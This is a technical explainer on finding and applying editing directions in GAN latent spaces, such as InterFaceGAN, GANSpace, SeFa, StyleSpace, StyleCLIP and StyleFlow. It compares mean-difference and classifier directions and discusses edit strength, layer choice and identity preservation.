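
Neither InterFaceGAN paper compares its directions with mean differences. The following derivation is therefore not theirs, but it starts from their model.

Let z be a standard Gaussian code, and suppose that an attribute's score depends only on nᵀz. Split the code into two parts,

z = (nᵀz)n + r

where r is everything perpendicular to n. In a standard Gaussian, r is independent of nᵀz. Selecting faces by their score therefore doesn't affect r, whose average is zero among both the high scorers and the low scorers. Subtracting the two averages leaves a multiple of n. In the ideal case, the top 2% of codes have an average nᵀz of 2.42 and the bottom 2% an average of −2.42, so the mean-difference vector is 4.84n.

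The best linear classifier's normal vector also points along n. The two groups differ only in their position along n, and r has the same distribution in every perpendicular direction, so tilting the boundary would add random variation from r without helping to separate the groups. Averaging and classifying therefore give the same direction, apart from sampling error. This holds even if the score isn't linear in nᵀz, as long as it always rises with nᵀz.

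For one type of classifier, the agreement in Z is even more general. Least-squares regression predicts a label t, equal to 1 or 0, with weights

Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, t)

The covariance of all the codes in Z is the identity matrix, and Cov(z, t) is always proportional to the difference of the two means. So if you trained this classifier on all 500,000 codes, its direction would match the mean difference even if the attribute had a curved boundary. Finding the same vector by both methods in Z therefore wouldn't show that the boundary is flat.

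The two methods diverge when some components vary more than others within each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means differ by Δμ, the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹Δμ. Take two components with

Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 1)

so the groups differ equally in both components, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The classifier direction is (1/4, 1), which makes an angle of 31° with the mean difference. It gives the first component less weight because differences there are harder to see among the variation. With two groups of equal size, it classifies about 71% of examples correctly, against 67% for the mean difference.

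The direction that classifies faces more accurately may be worse for editing them. In this example, a typical face with the attribute differs from one without it by 1 in each component. The mean difference reproduces that change exactly, but the classifier direction changes the first component by only a quarter as much as the second. It does so because the first component also varies a lot for other reasons, not because that component matters less to the attribute.

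Correlated variation can also lead a linear model to give weight to a measurement that contains none of the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this using brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives the two sensors weights of equal size, (1, −1).

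In a numerical example, two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first component. Because the two components are correlated, the best classifier points along (1, 2), about 63° away from the difference between the means. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the first component alone, so it is clearly the better detector. But editing along (1, 2) would put two-thirds of the total change into the second component, which has nothing to do with the attribute.

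Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert classifier weights back into the pattern that the signal produces in the data. In the Gaussian case above, you multiply the classifier direction by the covariance matrix, which gives ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. This is the mean difference, which you could have computed directly.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the SVM direction with the mean difference on the inner activations of image classifiers. They added timestamps to some pictures of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with interchangeable parts. They controlled these changes, so they could run the same image with and without a change and measure how the activations shifted. On all three datasets, and across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, the mean difference aligned better with the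 measured shift than the SVM direction did, although the SVM was better at separating the two groups. Rescaling the activations before fitting the SVM brought its direction closer to the measured shift, but the mean difference was still closer.

The measure somewhat favours averaging, since the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It's still the right measure for editing, which aims to reproduce that difference. Pahde and colleagues also prove that the units matter. If you multiply one component by ten, the mean difference grows tenfold in that component, while the weight from an unpenalised logistic regression (another linear classifier) shrinks to a tenth. The regression still classifies equally well, but its direction moves away from the change that editing should reproduce.

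These problems matter little for InterFaceGAN in Z, where the components have equal variances and are uncorrelated. Shen and colleagues should have been able to get nearly the same vectors there by averaging the same codes, without an SVM. W is different because training doesn't force its components to have equal variances or to be uncorrelated. Shen and colleagues suspect that linear boundaries in W may not be very accurate and suggest trying non-linear classifiers. *WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, 2021) replaces the straight path with a curved one and reports steeper and less entangled changes.

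Someone working in W can check whether the choice matters by computing both vectors from the same codes and measuring the angle between them. Some of that angle will come from sampling error. With 7,000 codes on each side, sampling error alone would tilt even an ideal mean difference in Z by 4 or 5 degrees, and the SVM adds error of its own. Sampling error could not explain an angle of 30 degrees, and the mean difference would then be the better vector to try first for editing. Both vectors would still include any attributes that tend to occur with the target attribute in the data, which InterFaceGAN addresses with projection (see "Changing one attribute while keeping others fixed"). The choice between averaging and classifying also comes up in language models (see "Building and applying a steering vector in a language model").

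## Finding directions without attribute labels

InterFaceGAN needs a predictor or hand labels for every attribute, and CelebA's labels cover only 40. They don't include camera distance or how high the hair stands above the forehead. To change such things, an editor can replace the classifier with, for example, a program that makes the desired edit or a phrase that describes it. An editor can also search the latent space for directions with no attribute in mind, then look at the results to find out what each one does.

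### Copying an edit that a program can make

White got his blur vector by running a filter over photographs, and the same trick works for any change that a short program can make. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used it to find vectors for zooming, shifting, rotating and recolouring. They worked mainly with BigGAN, a GAN that generates pictures in any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Their training looks for the vector v that minimises

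E[L(G(z + αv), edit(G(z), α))]

Here edit is the program, α sets the size of the edit, and L measures the difference between two images pixel by pixel. To learn a zoom, for example, the program crops the middle of a generated image and enlarges it. Gradient descent then adjusts v until moving the code along v produces nearly the same image. Jahanian and colleagues used 20,000 random codes and one vector for all the categories, and did not change the generator's weights.

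The vector can make changes that the program can't. When the program shifts a picture down, it leaves a blank strip at the top, which L excludes. The generator has to fill that strip, and it added sky above a daisy that moved down and grass below one that moved up. Brightening or darkening a landscape with a vector also switched it between night and day.

Jahanian and colleagues also tried letting a network F choose a different direction for each code z. They argued that this gains nothing if α can take any value. Two steps of size α must have the same effect as one step of size 2α, so F has to give the same direction after the first step as before it. This shows that the direction stays fixed along each path. It doesn't show that F can't depend on z, as they concluded, because in three dimensions F could point north at one height and east at another, and every path would still be straight.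 Curved paths that they trained with small fixed steps came closer to the requested zoom, but the straight path kept the pictures more realistic.

The same vector had different effects in different categories. A redness vector recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another vector turned red sports cars blue but couldn't recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the training photographs. To test whether variety in the training data limits how far an edit can go, Jahanian and colleagues generated 200 images in each of 100 categories at both ends of the edit. They compared how much the edited property differed between the two ends with its standard deviation in the training photographs. The zoom vector greatly changed the size of laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, but had much less effect on robins, which vary much less in size.

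Across the categories, the correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shifts, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. All four are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but squaring them shows that variety accounts for about 35% of the differences between categories in brightness and only 8 to 15% in the other three. Curved paths gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.60.

Changing the training data is a more direct test. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, with and without edited copies. With the copies, the digits held their shape under larger edits, and training the generator and the vector together allowed still larger ones. Neither method worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

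The only manual work is writing the program, and researchers know what the direction will change before training starts. But the method has the same limit as White's blur filter, so it doesn't work for attributes such as age.

### Principal components of W

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. No direction would stand out in Z, where points vary equally in every direction, but the distribution of points in W could reflect what the generator has learned about faces.

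Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, drew a million random codes, sent them through StyleGAN's mapping network and applied PCA to the resulting w codes. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN has no W, so they applied PCA to the activations y of its first linear layer instead. To get a direction in Z, they then used linear regression to find the vector u that best predicts each code z from its position x along the component:

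minimise Σ ‖x·u − z‖²

BigGAN took about an hour and a half.

The first components control large changes. On StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first mostly changed gender, and the second changed both gender and head rotation. In all the models Härkönen and colleagues tried, only about the first 20 components changed the viewpoint or layout. With pictures of cats, they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, which kept the pose and camera roughly constant while the cat and background changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the camera moved but the cat stayed much the same. Randomising eight arbitrary directions changed almost nothing. That is partly because the first eight components contain much more of the variance than any eight random directions, but variance alone wouldn't explain why they separate pose from appearance.

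PCA returns numbered directions, and a person has to find out what each one does. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with a slider for each component and a setting for the range of layers that receive the edit. The second component, which mixed several attributes, became a fairly pure head rotation when they applied it to only the first three layers. Component 10 changed hair colour when applied to layers 7 and 8. StyleGAN2 has 18 layers and therefore 171 possible ranges, so even the first 100 components give 17,100 combinations to check.

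Many of the directions also mix attributes. Making a car sportier moved it to an open road, and the male end of a gender edit tended to put a microphone in front of the face. PCA actually encourages such mixtures. Suppose that W stored age and eyeglasses along two perpendicular axes with a variance of 1 each, and that their correlation was 0.3 because older people wear glasses more often. The covariance matrix is then

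(1, 0.3; 0.3, 1)

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its first component is (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.3. This is age and glasses in equal parts, and the result would be the same for any positive correlation. A mean-difference vector for age would point along (1, 0.3), so it would include much less of the glasses. Unequal variances would make PCA's mixture less extreme, but PCA looks for large variation, and attributes that occur together vary more as a pair than either does alone.

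### SeFa: the direction that changes the first layer most

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found directions without generating a single image. Their method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), uses only the weights of the layer that receives the code. In PGGAN, this layer computes y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset. If you move the code by αn, the output becomes

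A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The change αAn is the same whatever the starting code. If An were zero, the edit would do nothing to the image at all. Shen and Zhou therefore looked for the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible:

maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

To solve this, subtract λ(nᵀn − 1) from the quantity being maximised and set the derivative with respect to n to zero. This gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or

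AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix scales without turning. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the next-largest eigenvalues are further directions, all perpendicular to one another.

Take the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Raising the first number in the code by 1 changes the output by (3, 4), which has length 5. Raising the second changes it by (0, 5), also of length 5, so the two numbers seem equally important. But

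AᵀA = (25, 20; 20, 25)

has the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 45 and the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 5. A unit step along the first changes the output by √45, or about 6.7, while a unit step along the second changes it by only √5, or about 2.2. SeFa would put (1, 1)/√2 at the top of its list.

For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into a layer's styles, and stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions for all of them together. The calculation takes less than a second. As with GANSpace, a person then has to move a slider and name the result. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions for each group of layers. In an anime-face generator, 12 directions for the lowest layers made an obvious change, and 12 had a recognisable meaning. For the middle layers, both counts were 26.

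They also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN, using the re-scoring test from the InterFaceGAN journal paper. SeFa did nearly as well on pose (a score change of 0.51, against 0.53 for InterFaceGAN) and gender (0.55 against 0.59). It did worse on age (0.34 against 0.50), and its gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, more than twice as much as InterFaceGAN's did.

SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses, which Shen and Zhou say is because glasses aren't a large enough variation to meet its objective. They also say that one SeFa direction covers both age and glasses, because older people in the data wear glasses more often. In their table, however, the glasses row is identical to the gender row, and the glasses score rises by only 0.09. In the 2 × 2 example, SeFa would also miss glasses if they depended on (1, −1)/√2. A large change at the first layer doesn't always produce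 a large change in the picture, and a small change can still matter to the person editing it.

SeFa is more closely related to GANSpace than it looks. When z is a standard Gaussian code, the covariance of y = Az + b is AAᵀ, so PCA on y finds the eigenvectors of AAᵀ. Regressing one of these, v, back to Z gives a multiple of Aᵀv. This is an eigenvector of AᵀA, because

AᵀA(Aᵀv) = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) = λAᵀv

On a generator's first linear layer, then, the two methods give the same directions, and GANSpace merely estimates from samples what SeFa computes exactly.

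GANSpace and SeFa differ on StyleGAN, where GANSpace measures how much the codes vary in W and SeFa measures how strongly the styles respond to a step of fixed length. The visible variation depends on both. Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on StyleGAN faces, and their users preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time. SeFa also changed the score for the intended attribute slightly more (0.38 against 0.33). Someone had to choose a direction for each attribute in both methods, so those choices could explain some of the gap.

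PCA and SeFa return perpendicular directions in W. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) points out that interpretable directions don't have to be perpendicular and uses a method that can drop this requirement.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

That method comes from Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*. They observed that moving along a random direction usually changes several things at once, so the effects of different directions overlap and are hard to distinguish. They therefore trained a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which has to recognise them by their effects. Each training step works as follows:

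1. Draw a random code z, one of the K directions, dₖ, and a distance ε between −6 and 6 (but not within 0.5 of zero).
2. Generate the two images G(z) and G(z + εdₖ).
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which guesses the number of the direction, k, and the distance, ε.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and all the directions to reduce

(error in guessing k) + 0.25 × (error in guessing ε)

The generator stays fixed. The second term prevents a direction from becoming easy to recognise by turning every picture into the same image. Directions could also become easy to recognise by growing very long, so Voynov and Babenko fixed their length at 1. For PGGAN they used 200 directions and 200,000 training steps.

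Voynov and Babenko unexpectedly found a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the object unchanged, an edit few people would have thought to train a classifier for. They used it to make training data for a network that separates objects from backgrounds. *LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) found a similar direction with a different label-free method, using pictures of one kind of bird. The direction also worked on other categories.

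The results on faces were much weaker. Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning whether each direction consistently changed a single, easily understood property. The table gives the proportion of "yes" answers and the reconstructor's accuracy at recognising the directions.

| Generator | Judged interpretable: trained directions | Judged interpretable: random directions | Recognised: trained directions | Recognised: random directions |
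|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Anime faces | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| PGGAN faces | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| BigGAN | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

On PGGAN, training made the directions much easier for a network to tell apart, yet people found them no more interpretable than random ones. This can happen because the objective rewards only distinctness. A direction that adds age and glasses is easy to tell apart from one that turns the head and darkens the hair, even though each mixes two attributes. The method can still be useful on faces, because 30% of 200 directions gives 60 interpretable ones, but someone has to look at all 200 to find them.

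### Why label-free methods need assumptions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that these difficulties have no general solution. A disentangled representation keeps the independent properties of the data separate, such as age in one number and glasses in another. They showed that learning one without supervision is impossible unless you make assumptions about both the model and the data.

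A small example shows why. Suppose that a generator G has a Gaussian code of two numbers, where z₁ sets a face's age and z₂ its glasses. Now build a second generator that rotates its code by 45 degrees before using it:

G′(z₁, z₂) = G((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so G′ produces the same faces as G, equally often. But raising z₁ in G′ changes both age and glasses. A GAN's discriminator receives only images, so it cannot distinguish G from G′, however many it receives. If a trained GAN does keep age and glasses on separate axes, the cause must be something other than the training images, such as its architecture.

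The theorem doesn't rule out GANSpace or SeFa, because they use a generator's inner workings as well as its images. But each method relies on an assumption about what makes a direction meaningful: large variance in W for GANSpace, a large effect on the first layer for SeFa, and being easy for a network to recognise for Voynov and Babenko's method. These assumptions can fail, as SeFa's did with eyeglasses. They can also allow more than one answer. If AᵀA has two equal eigenvalues, any mixture of the two eigenvectors solves SeFa's problem equally well, so SeFa can't separate the attributes.

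Locatello and colleagues also trained many models designed to separate properties, and found that they seemingly couldn't pick out the good ones without some labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores for disentanglement don't always agree. In face editing, a person supplies the missing labels by looking at the results and naming them. People who use sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into many features, also have to name what they find (see "Checking whether a steering vector works").

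### Single channels in StyleSpace

StyleGAN's architecture may already separate attributes, since each style acts on the output of a single filter, which may respond to one kind of thing. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman therefore edited StyleGAN2's styles directly in *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020). A 1024 × 1024 generator has 9,088 style channels, each a single number, and Wu and colleagues call the space they form StyleSpace, or S. Of these channels, 3,040 affect only colour and the other 6,048 control the feature maps.

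"StyleSpace Analysis" first scored each space by how far each number in a code relates to only one attribute, with 1 as a perfect score. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. The score measures only individual numbers, and in a Gaussian space like Z the axes are no more special than any other direction, so Z may still have good directions despite its low score. The high score for S is evidence that its individual axes correspond to attributes.

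To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 faces. For each face and channel, they calculated which parts of the picture would change most if the channel's value changed slightly. They then used a segmentation network, which labels every region of a picture as hair, mouth, clothes and so on, to find the region that overlapped most with those parts. They kept a channel if the same region came first in most of the faces and at least twice as often as any other region. This left 1,871 channels, mostly for clothes and hair. They allow very fine control, and four channels for the ear, for example, separately adjust its visibility and shape and the presence of an earring. A person still has to name the channels, but the search is short because Wu and colleagues considered the effects of between four and ten of the ten most localised channels for each region meaningful.

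Someone who wants a particular attribute can start from 10 to 30 example faces that have it. For each channel, take the examples' values, subtract the average over all generated faces and divide by the standard deviation over those faces. The channel's relevance is then

|mean over the examples| / (standard deviation over the examples)

so a relevant channel is far from normal, and by a similar amount in every example. This is the averaging method again, applied one channel at a time and with no need for faces that lack the attribute. With so few examples and 6,048 channels, some irrelevant channels will score highly by chance. Restricting the search to the right region helps. In a test on smiles, sideburns and grey hair, 20 examples put a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time when Wu and colleagues considered only channels that were active in the relevant area.

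Wu and colleagues found a single controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes. The other ten included "young" and "chubby", which change many parts of a face at once. They also edited gender, grey hair and lipstick by equal amounts using their channels, GANSpace directions and InterFaceGAN directions, and measured the average change in the other attributes' classifier scores. Their channels changed the other attributes least at every strength they tried.

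### Directions from text

CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, made it possible to describe an edit in words. OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million captioned images from the web. They turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to a sentence that describes it. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu et al., 2021) combined CLIP with StyleGAN2 in three ways.

The simplest of these methods adjusts one face's code by gradient descent until the picture matches the text, with penalties for moving far from the original code and for changing the person's identity. Each edit took 98 seconds, and the method was sensitive to its settings. Another method trains a small network for each phrase. Training took 10 to 12 hours, after which the network could choose a separate step for each face in 75 milliseconds. Although the network could move every face differently, the steps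 for a given phrase were quite similar. For eight phrases, such as "surprised" and "curly hair", the average cosine between the steps for different faces was 0.73 to 0.84, where 1 would mean identical directions. This supports using one fixed vector for each phrase.

The third way produces such a vector, in StyleSpace:

1. Write a phrase for the attribute and a neutral one, such as "a sports car" and "a car". Put each into a bank of sentence templates, such as "a cropped photo of…", average the CLIP vectors of the resulting sentences, and subtract the neutral average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is Δt.
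2. For each style channel c, generate 100 pairs of images with the channel's value moved up and down by five standard deviations. Record the change in the CLIP vector of each pair, Δi_c.
3. Average Δi_c · Δt over the pairs. The result, R_c, measures how far the channel moves a picture in the direction that the words describe.
4. Use R_c as the channel's component in the latent direction if its size is at least a threshold β, and zero otherwise.

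The first step is again a mean difference, this time between sentences. The second step takes about four hours but doesn't depend on the phrase, so each new edit takes only 72 milliseconds. The threshold β controls how many channels the edit changes. For "grey hair", a high β changed only the hair, while a low one also added wrinkles and altered the shape of the face. The best value depends on the edit, since wrinkles are unwanted when changing hair colour, but someone who asks for "old" wants all of these changes.

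The fixed direction worked better than the per-phrase networks for common attributes, such as removing wrinkles. It failed for "Trump", changing the hair and expression but not capturing the person's identity. Patashnik and colleagues also had trouble making large changes in varied datasets. They could turn tigers into lions but were less successful at turning them into wolves. The editor doesn't have to supply attribute labels, but the method still relies on the captions that trained CLIP to connect words with pictures. Any association in those captions, such as grey hair with old age, can enter Δt.

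### Labels, computing time and names

| Method | What it needs besides the generator | Reported cost | Who names the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahanian and colleagues | A program that makes the edit | Training on 20,000 codes | The editor, in advance |
| GANSpace | Nothing | 2 minutes (StyleGAN), 1.5 hours (BigGAN) | A person with sliders, afterwards |
| SeFa | Nothing | Under 1 second | A person with sliders, afterwards |
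| Voynov and Babenko | Nothing | 200,000 training steps for PGGAN | A person looking at each direction, afterwards |
| StyleSpace | A segmentation network, or 10–30 examples | Analysis of 1,000 images to find local channels | The network names the region and a person the effect, or the examples define the attribute |
| StyleCLIP's fixed direction | CLIP and two phrases | 4 hours once, then 72 milliseconds per edit | The editor, in advance |

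Checking the directions usually takes longer than computing them. SeFa runs in less than a second, but a person needs far longer to check 50 directions for each group of layers. Someone who already knows which attribute to change can usually find a direction faster with a phrase or 20 examples than by searching, and a classifier may still be worth the extra work if the edit has to be accurate. Searching is more useful for discovering what a generator can do, as the background direction showed.

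Unnamed directions are also a problem in research that depends on knowing what each direction means. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, rejects GANSpace because its directions are only sometimes recognisable and many remain entangled. The study instead uses SliderSpace, a newer tool that supplies named controls for an image generator.

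## Applying an edit: how far to move and at which layer

Whichever method supplies the direction n, the edit is the same addition:

z_edit = z + αn

The editor still has to choose the strength α, the latent space and, in StyleGAN, which of the 18 layers receive the edited code. These choices affect one another. A strength that works when every layer receives the edit may be too weak when only two do, and a unit step in W is not equivalent to a unit step in Z.

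### The distance effect

Shen and colleagues moved PGGAN codes along their gender direction and found that edits worked well near the boundary. Farther out, the face changed so much that it no longer looked like the same person. They call this the distance effect and set the limit at 5 units from the boundary.

The limit applies to the code's final position, nᵀz + α, not to α itself. If one face starts at nᵀz = −2 and another at +2, an edit of α = 4 moves them to 2 and 6, which is safe for the first face but too far for the second.

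The threshold of 5 is a rule of thumb that Shen and colleagues chose, illustrating its effect with pictures of gender edits. Gender is a harsh test, because changing a face's apparent sex can make it look like a different person however far the edit moves.

In StyleGAN, the choice between Z and W matters most for long edits. Near the boundary, edits in the two spaces looked much the same. Farther out in Z, turning the head also changed the skin colour, and ageing a face changed its shape and hair length. Long edits in W had fewer of these side effects. StyleGAN could also turn an adult into a child, which Shen and colleagues say PGGAN could not do. They credit the more varied faces in StyleGAN's training set, FFHQ.

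### Length and position in 512 dimensions

For a code that starts on the boundary, nᵀz is zero, so the step is perpendicular to the code. Pythagoras gives the new length of a typical code:

‖z + αn‖ = √(512 + α²)

With α = 5 this is √537, or about 23.2, compared with 22.6 before the edit. The lengths of random codes have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the edited code's length is ordinary. The edit also turns the code by only 12°, whereas two unrelated codes are about 90° apart. But the edited code is five standard deviations from the centre along n, where random codes almost never lie.

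The person disappears well before n swamps the rest of the code, which would take an α of about 20. Perhaps moving along n also changes other features, and a shift of five standard deviations in those is enough to make the face look like someone else. The generator also had almost no training on codes moved this far, so it may draw them badly.

Moving in a straight line from one face's code to another's causes the opposite problem, because the code's length changes a great deal along the way. White calculated that in 100 dimensions, where random codes have a length of about 10, the point halfway between two of them has a length of only about 7, more than four standard deviations too short. In 512 dimensions, the length falls from 22.6 to 16, a drop of more than nine standard deviations.

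White's remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(q₁, q₂; μ) = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two codes, θ is the angle between them, and μ runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes are nearly perpendicular, so each gets a weight of about 0.71 at the halfway point instead of 0.5, which keeps the length at 10. In White's pictures from DCGAN, the straight path gave weak images in the middle, but the arc did not.

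Keeping the length of z fixed does little for an attribute edit. Rotating z towards n instead of adding αn holds the length at exactly 22.6 and avoids the extra 0.6, but a code that ends up 5 units along n is still five standard deviations out. Even White's problem mostly goes away in a generator that normalises its input, as Karras and colleagues describe. Rescaling the points on the straight line puts them on the same arc, so the two methods pass through the same images at different speeds.

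### Re-scoring an edited face

To re-score an edit, you run the attribute predictor on the face before and after, then subtract the first score from the second. If you also score the other attributes, you can see what else the edit changed (see "Changing one attribute while keeping others fixed").

Because the score can't exceed 1, the average can rise only so far. If half the faces are already smiling, an edit that makes every face smile raises the average by only 0.5, so the rise of 0.50 that Shen and colleagues report for smiling in W may be close to the maximum. Few faces start with glasses, so the rise of 0.41 for glasses leaves plenty of room. The limit also hides edits that are too strong. Once a face scores 1 for smiling, a larger α can't lower its score, even if the edit makes the face look like a different person.

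A worse problem is that the same predictor selected the examples that produced n and scores the edit, so re-scoring can miss its errors, as in the earlier example of grey hair and age. A second network trained on CelebA might miss them too, because it would have learned from the same labels, including quirks such as the link between dark and blurry photographs that White noticed. An independent check needs either a different network trained on different data or people who judge the pictures without knowing which method made them. Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of check in *StyleFlow*. They measured identity with a face recogniser not used to train their editor, and they asked 25 people which of two edited pictures better preserved the person.

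Known facts about the image, where they exist, provide an even better check on an edit. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, trained generators on computer-rendered scenes, such as a robot arm holding an object, in which a few known settings determine every pixel. They used the same network to train and test their edits, but it predicted those settings with over 99% accuracy on held-out renderings, so its errors are unlikely to have affected the results much. Real photographs don't come with known settings, so for those they used human assessors.

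### What each layer contributes

Editing only some of StyleGAN's layers gives each layer its own code, so the result is a code in W+. Shen and colleagues divided the 18 layers into five groups, applied the W directions to one group at a time, and measured the results. In each cell of the table, the first number is the rise in the attribute's score, and the second is the change in identity, where 0 means no change and larger numbers mean the faces look less alike.

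| Attribute | All layers | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Smile | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Age | 0.54 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Gender | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.37 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
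| Eyeglasses | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

Pose depends mostly on layers 0–1 and gender almost entirely on layers 2–3. The last ten layers barely affect any of the five attributes. They mainly control texture, such as skin colour and background, which the predictor doesn't score.

Choosing layers helps some edits much more than others. Layers 4–5 add slightly more age than layers 2–3 and change identity only half as much. Choosing layers helps little with gender, because the layers that change it also account for nearly all the change in identity. In every row, the five separate score increases add up to more than the increase from editing all layers together, probably because the score has a ceiling.

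Abdal and colleagues found their own layer ranges by experiment:

- head turning and tilting: layers 0–3
- expression: 4–5
- age: 4–7
- gender: 0–7
- lighting: 7–11

These ranges agree fairly well with the table, except that the range for gender is wider. Adding glasses used layers 0–5, but removing them used only 0–2, so the best range can depend on whether the edit adds or removes a feature. Steering a language model also requires choosing a layer and a strength (see "Building and applying a steering vector in a language model").

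### How much an edit changes identity

To get the identity figures, Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network that turns each face into 256 numbers, then took the cosine distance between the original face's numbers and the edited face's. This table compares edits in three spaces, with all layers edited in W.

| Attribute | PGGAN, Z | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
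| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In PGGAN, gender edits change identity most and smile edits change it least. Shen and colleagues conclude that W preserves identity best, which is true of every attribute except pose.

Part of W's advantage in preserving identity comes from making smaller changes. In Shen and Zhou's comparison, the gender edit raised the gender score by 0.45 in W and 0.59 in PGGAN. If the identity test used edits of these sizes, identity changed by 0.89 per unit of gender score in W and 1.03 in PGGAN, a much smaller relative gap than between the raw identity changes of 0.40 and 0.61. The age edit is more convincing evidence for W because it raised the age score slightly more than PGGAN's did (0.54 against 0.50) and changed identity about half as much.

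*Enjoy Your Editing* (2021) groups edits by how much the target attribute changed, then compares methods within each group. This is fairer than comparing them at equal α, since a unit step changes the attribute by a different amount in each space.

Shen and colleagues point out that large head turns make recognition difficult and that people use glasses as a disguise, so some of the "identity change" in those rows may come from the recogniser failing to match pictures of the same person. A generated face also has no real person behind it. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022) note in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* that identity here can only mean whether people or a recogniser match two pictures as the same person.

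### Curved paths for long edits

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail over long distances because it assumes a straight path, and they suggest non-linear models. Abdal and colleagues built one called StyleFlow. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that can run in either direction without losing information, and edits a face in four steps:

1. Measure the face's attributes as 17 numbers, nine of which describe the lighting.
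2. Run the flow backwards on the face's w code and these numbers. The result is a code for what the attributes leave undescribed.
3. Change the chosen attribute, for example from age 20 to age 60, and run the flow forwards to get a new w.
4. Apply the new w only at the layers suited to that edit.

The editor specifies a target age instead of tuning α, and the path depends on the starting face. For a single kind of edit, the steps for different faces pointed up to 36° apart. Even at 36°, one step has 81% of its length along the other, so a fixed vector is a fair approximation despite the difference.

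StyleFlow's advantage was clearest when Abdal and colleagues changed lighting, pose and expression one after another. The recogniser still matched 95% of StyleFlow's edited faces to the original person, compared with 55% for GANSpace and 30% for InterFaceGAN. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a small test set. They also retrained InterFaceGAN on StyleFlow's 10,000 faces, a fiftieth of InterFaceGAN's usual sample, so its vectors may have been noisier than normal.

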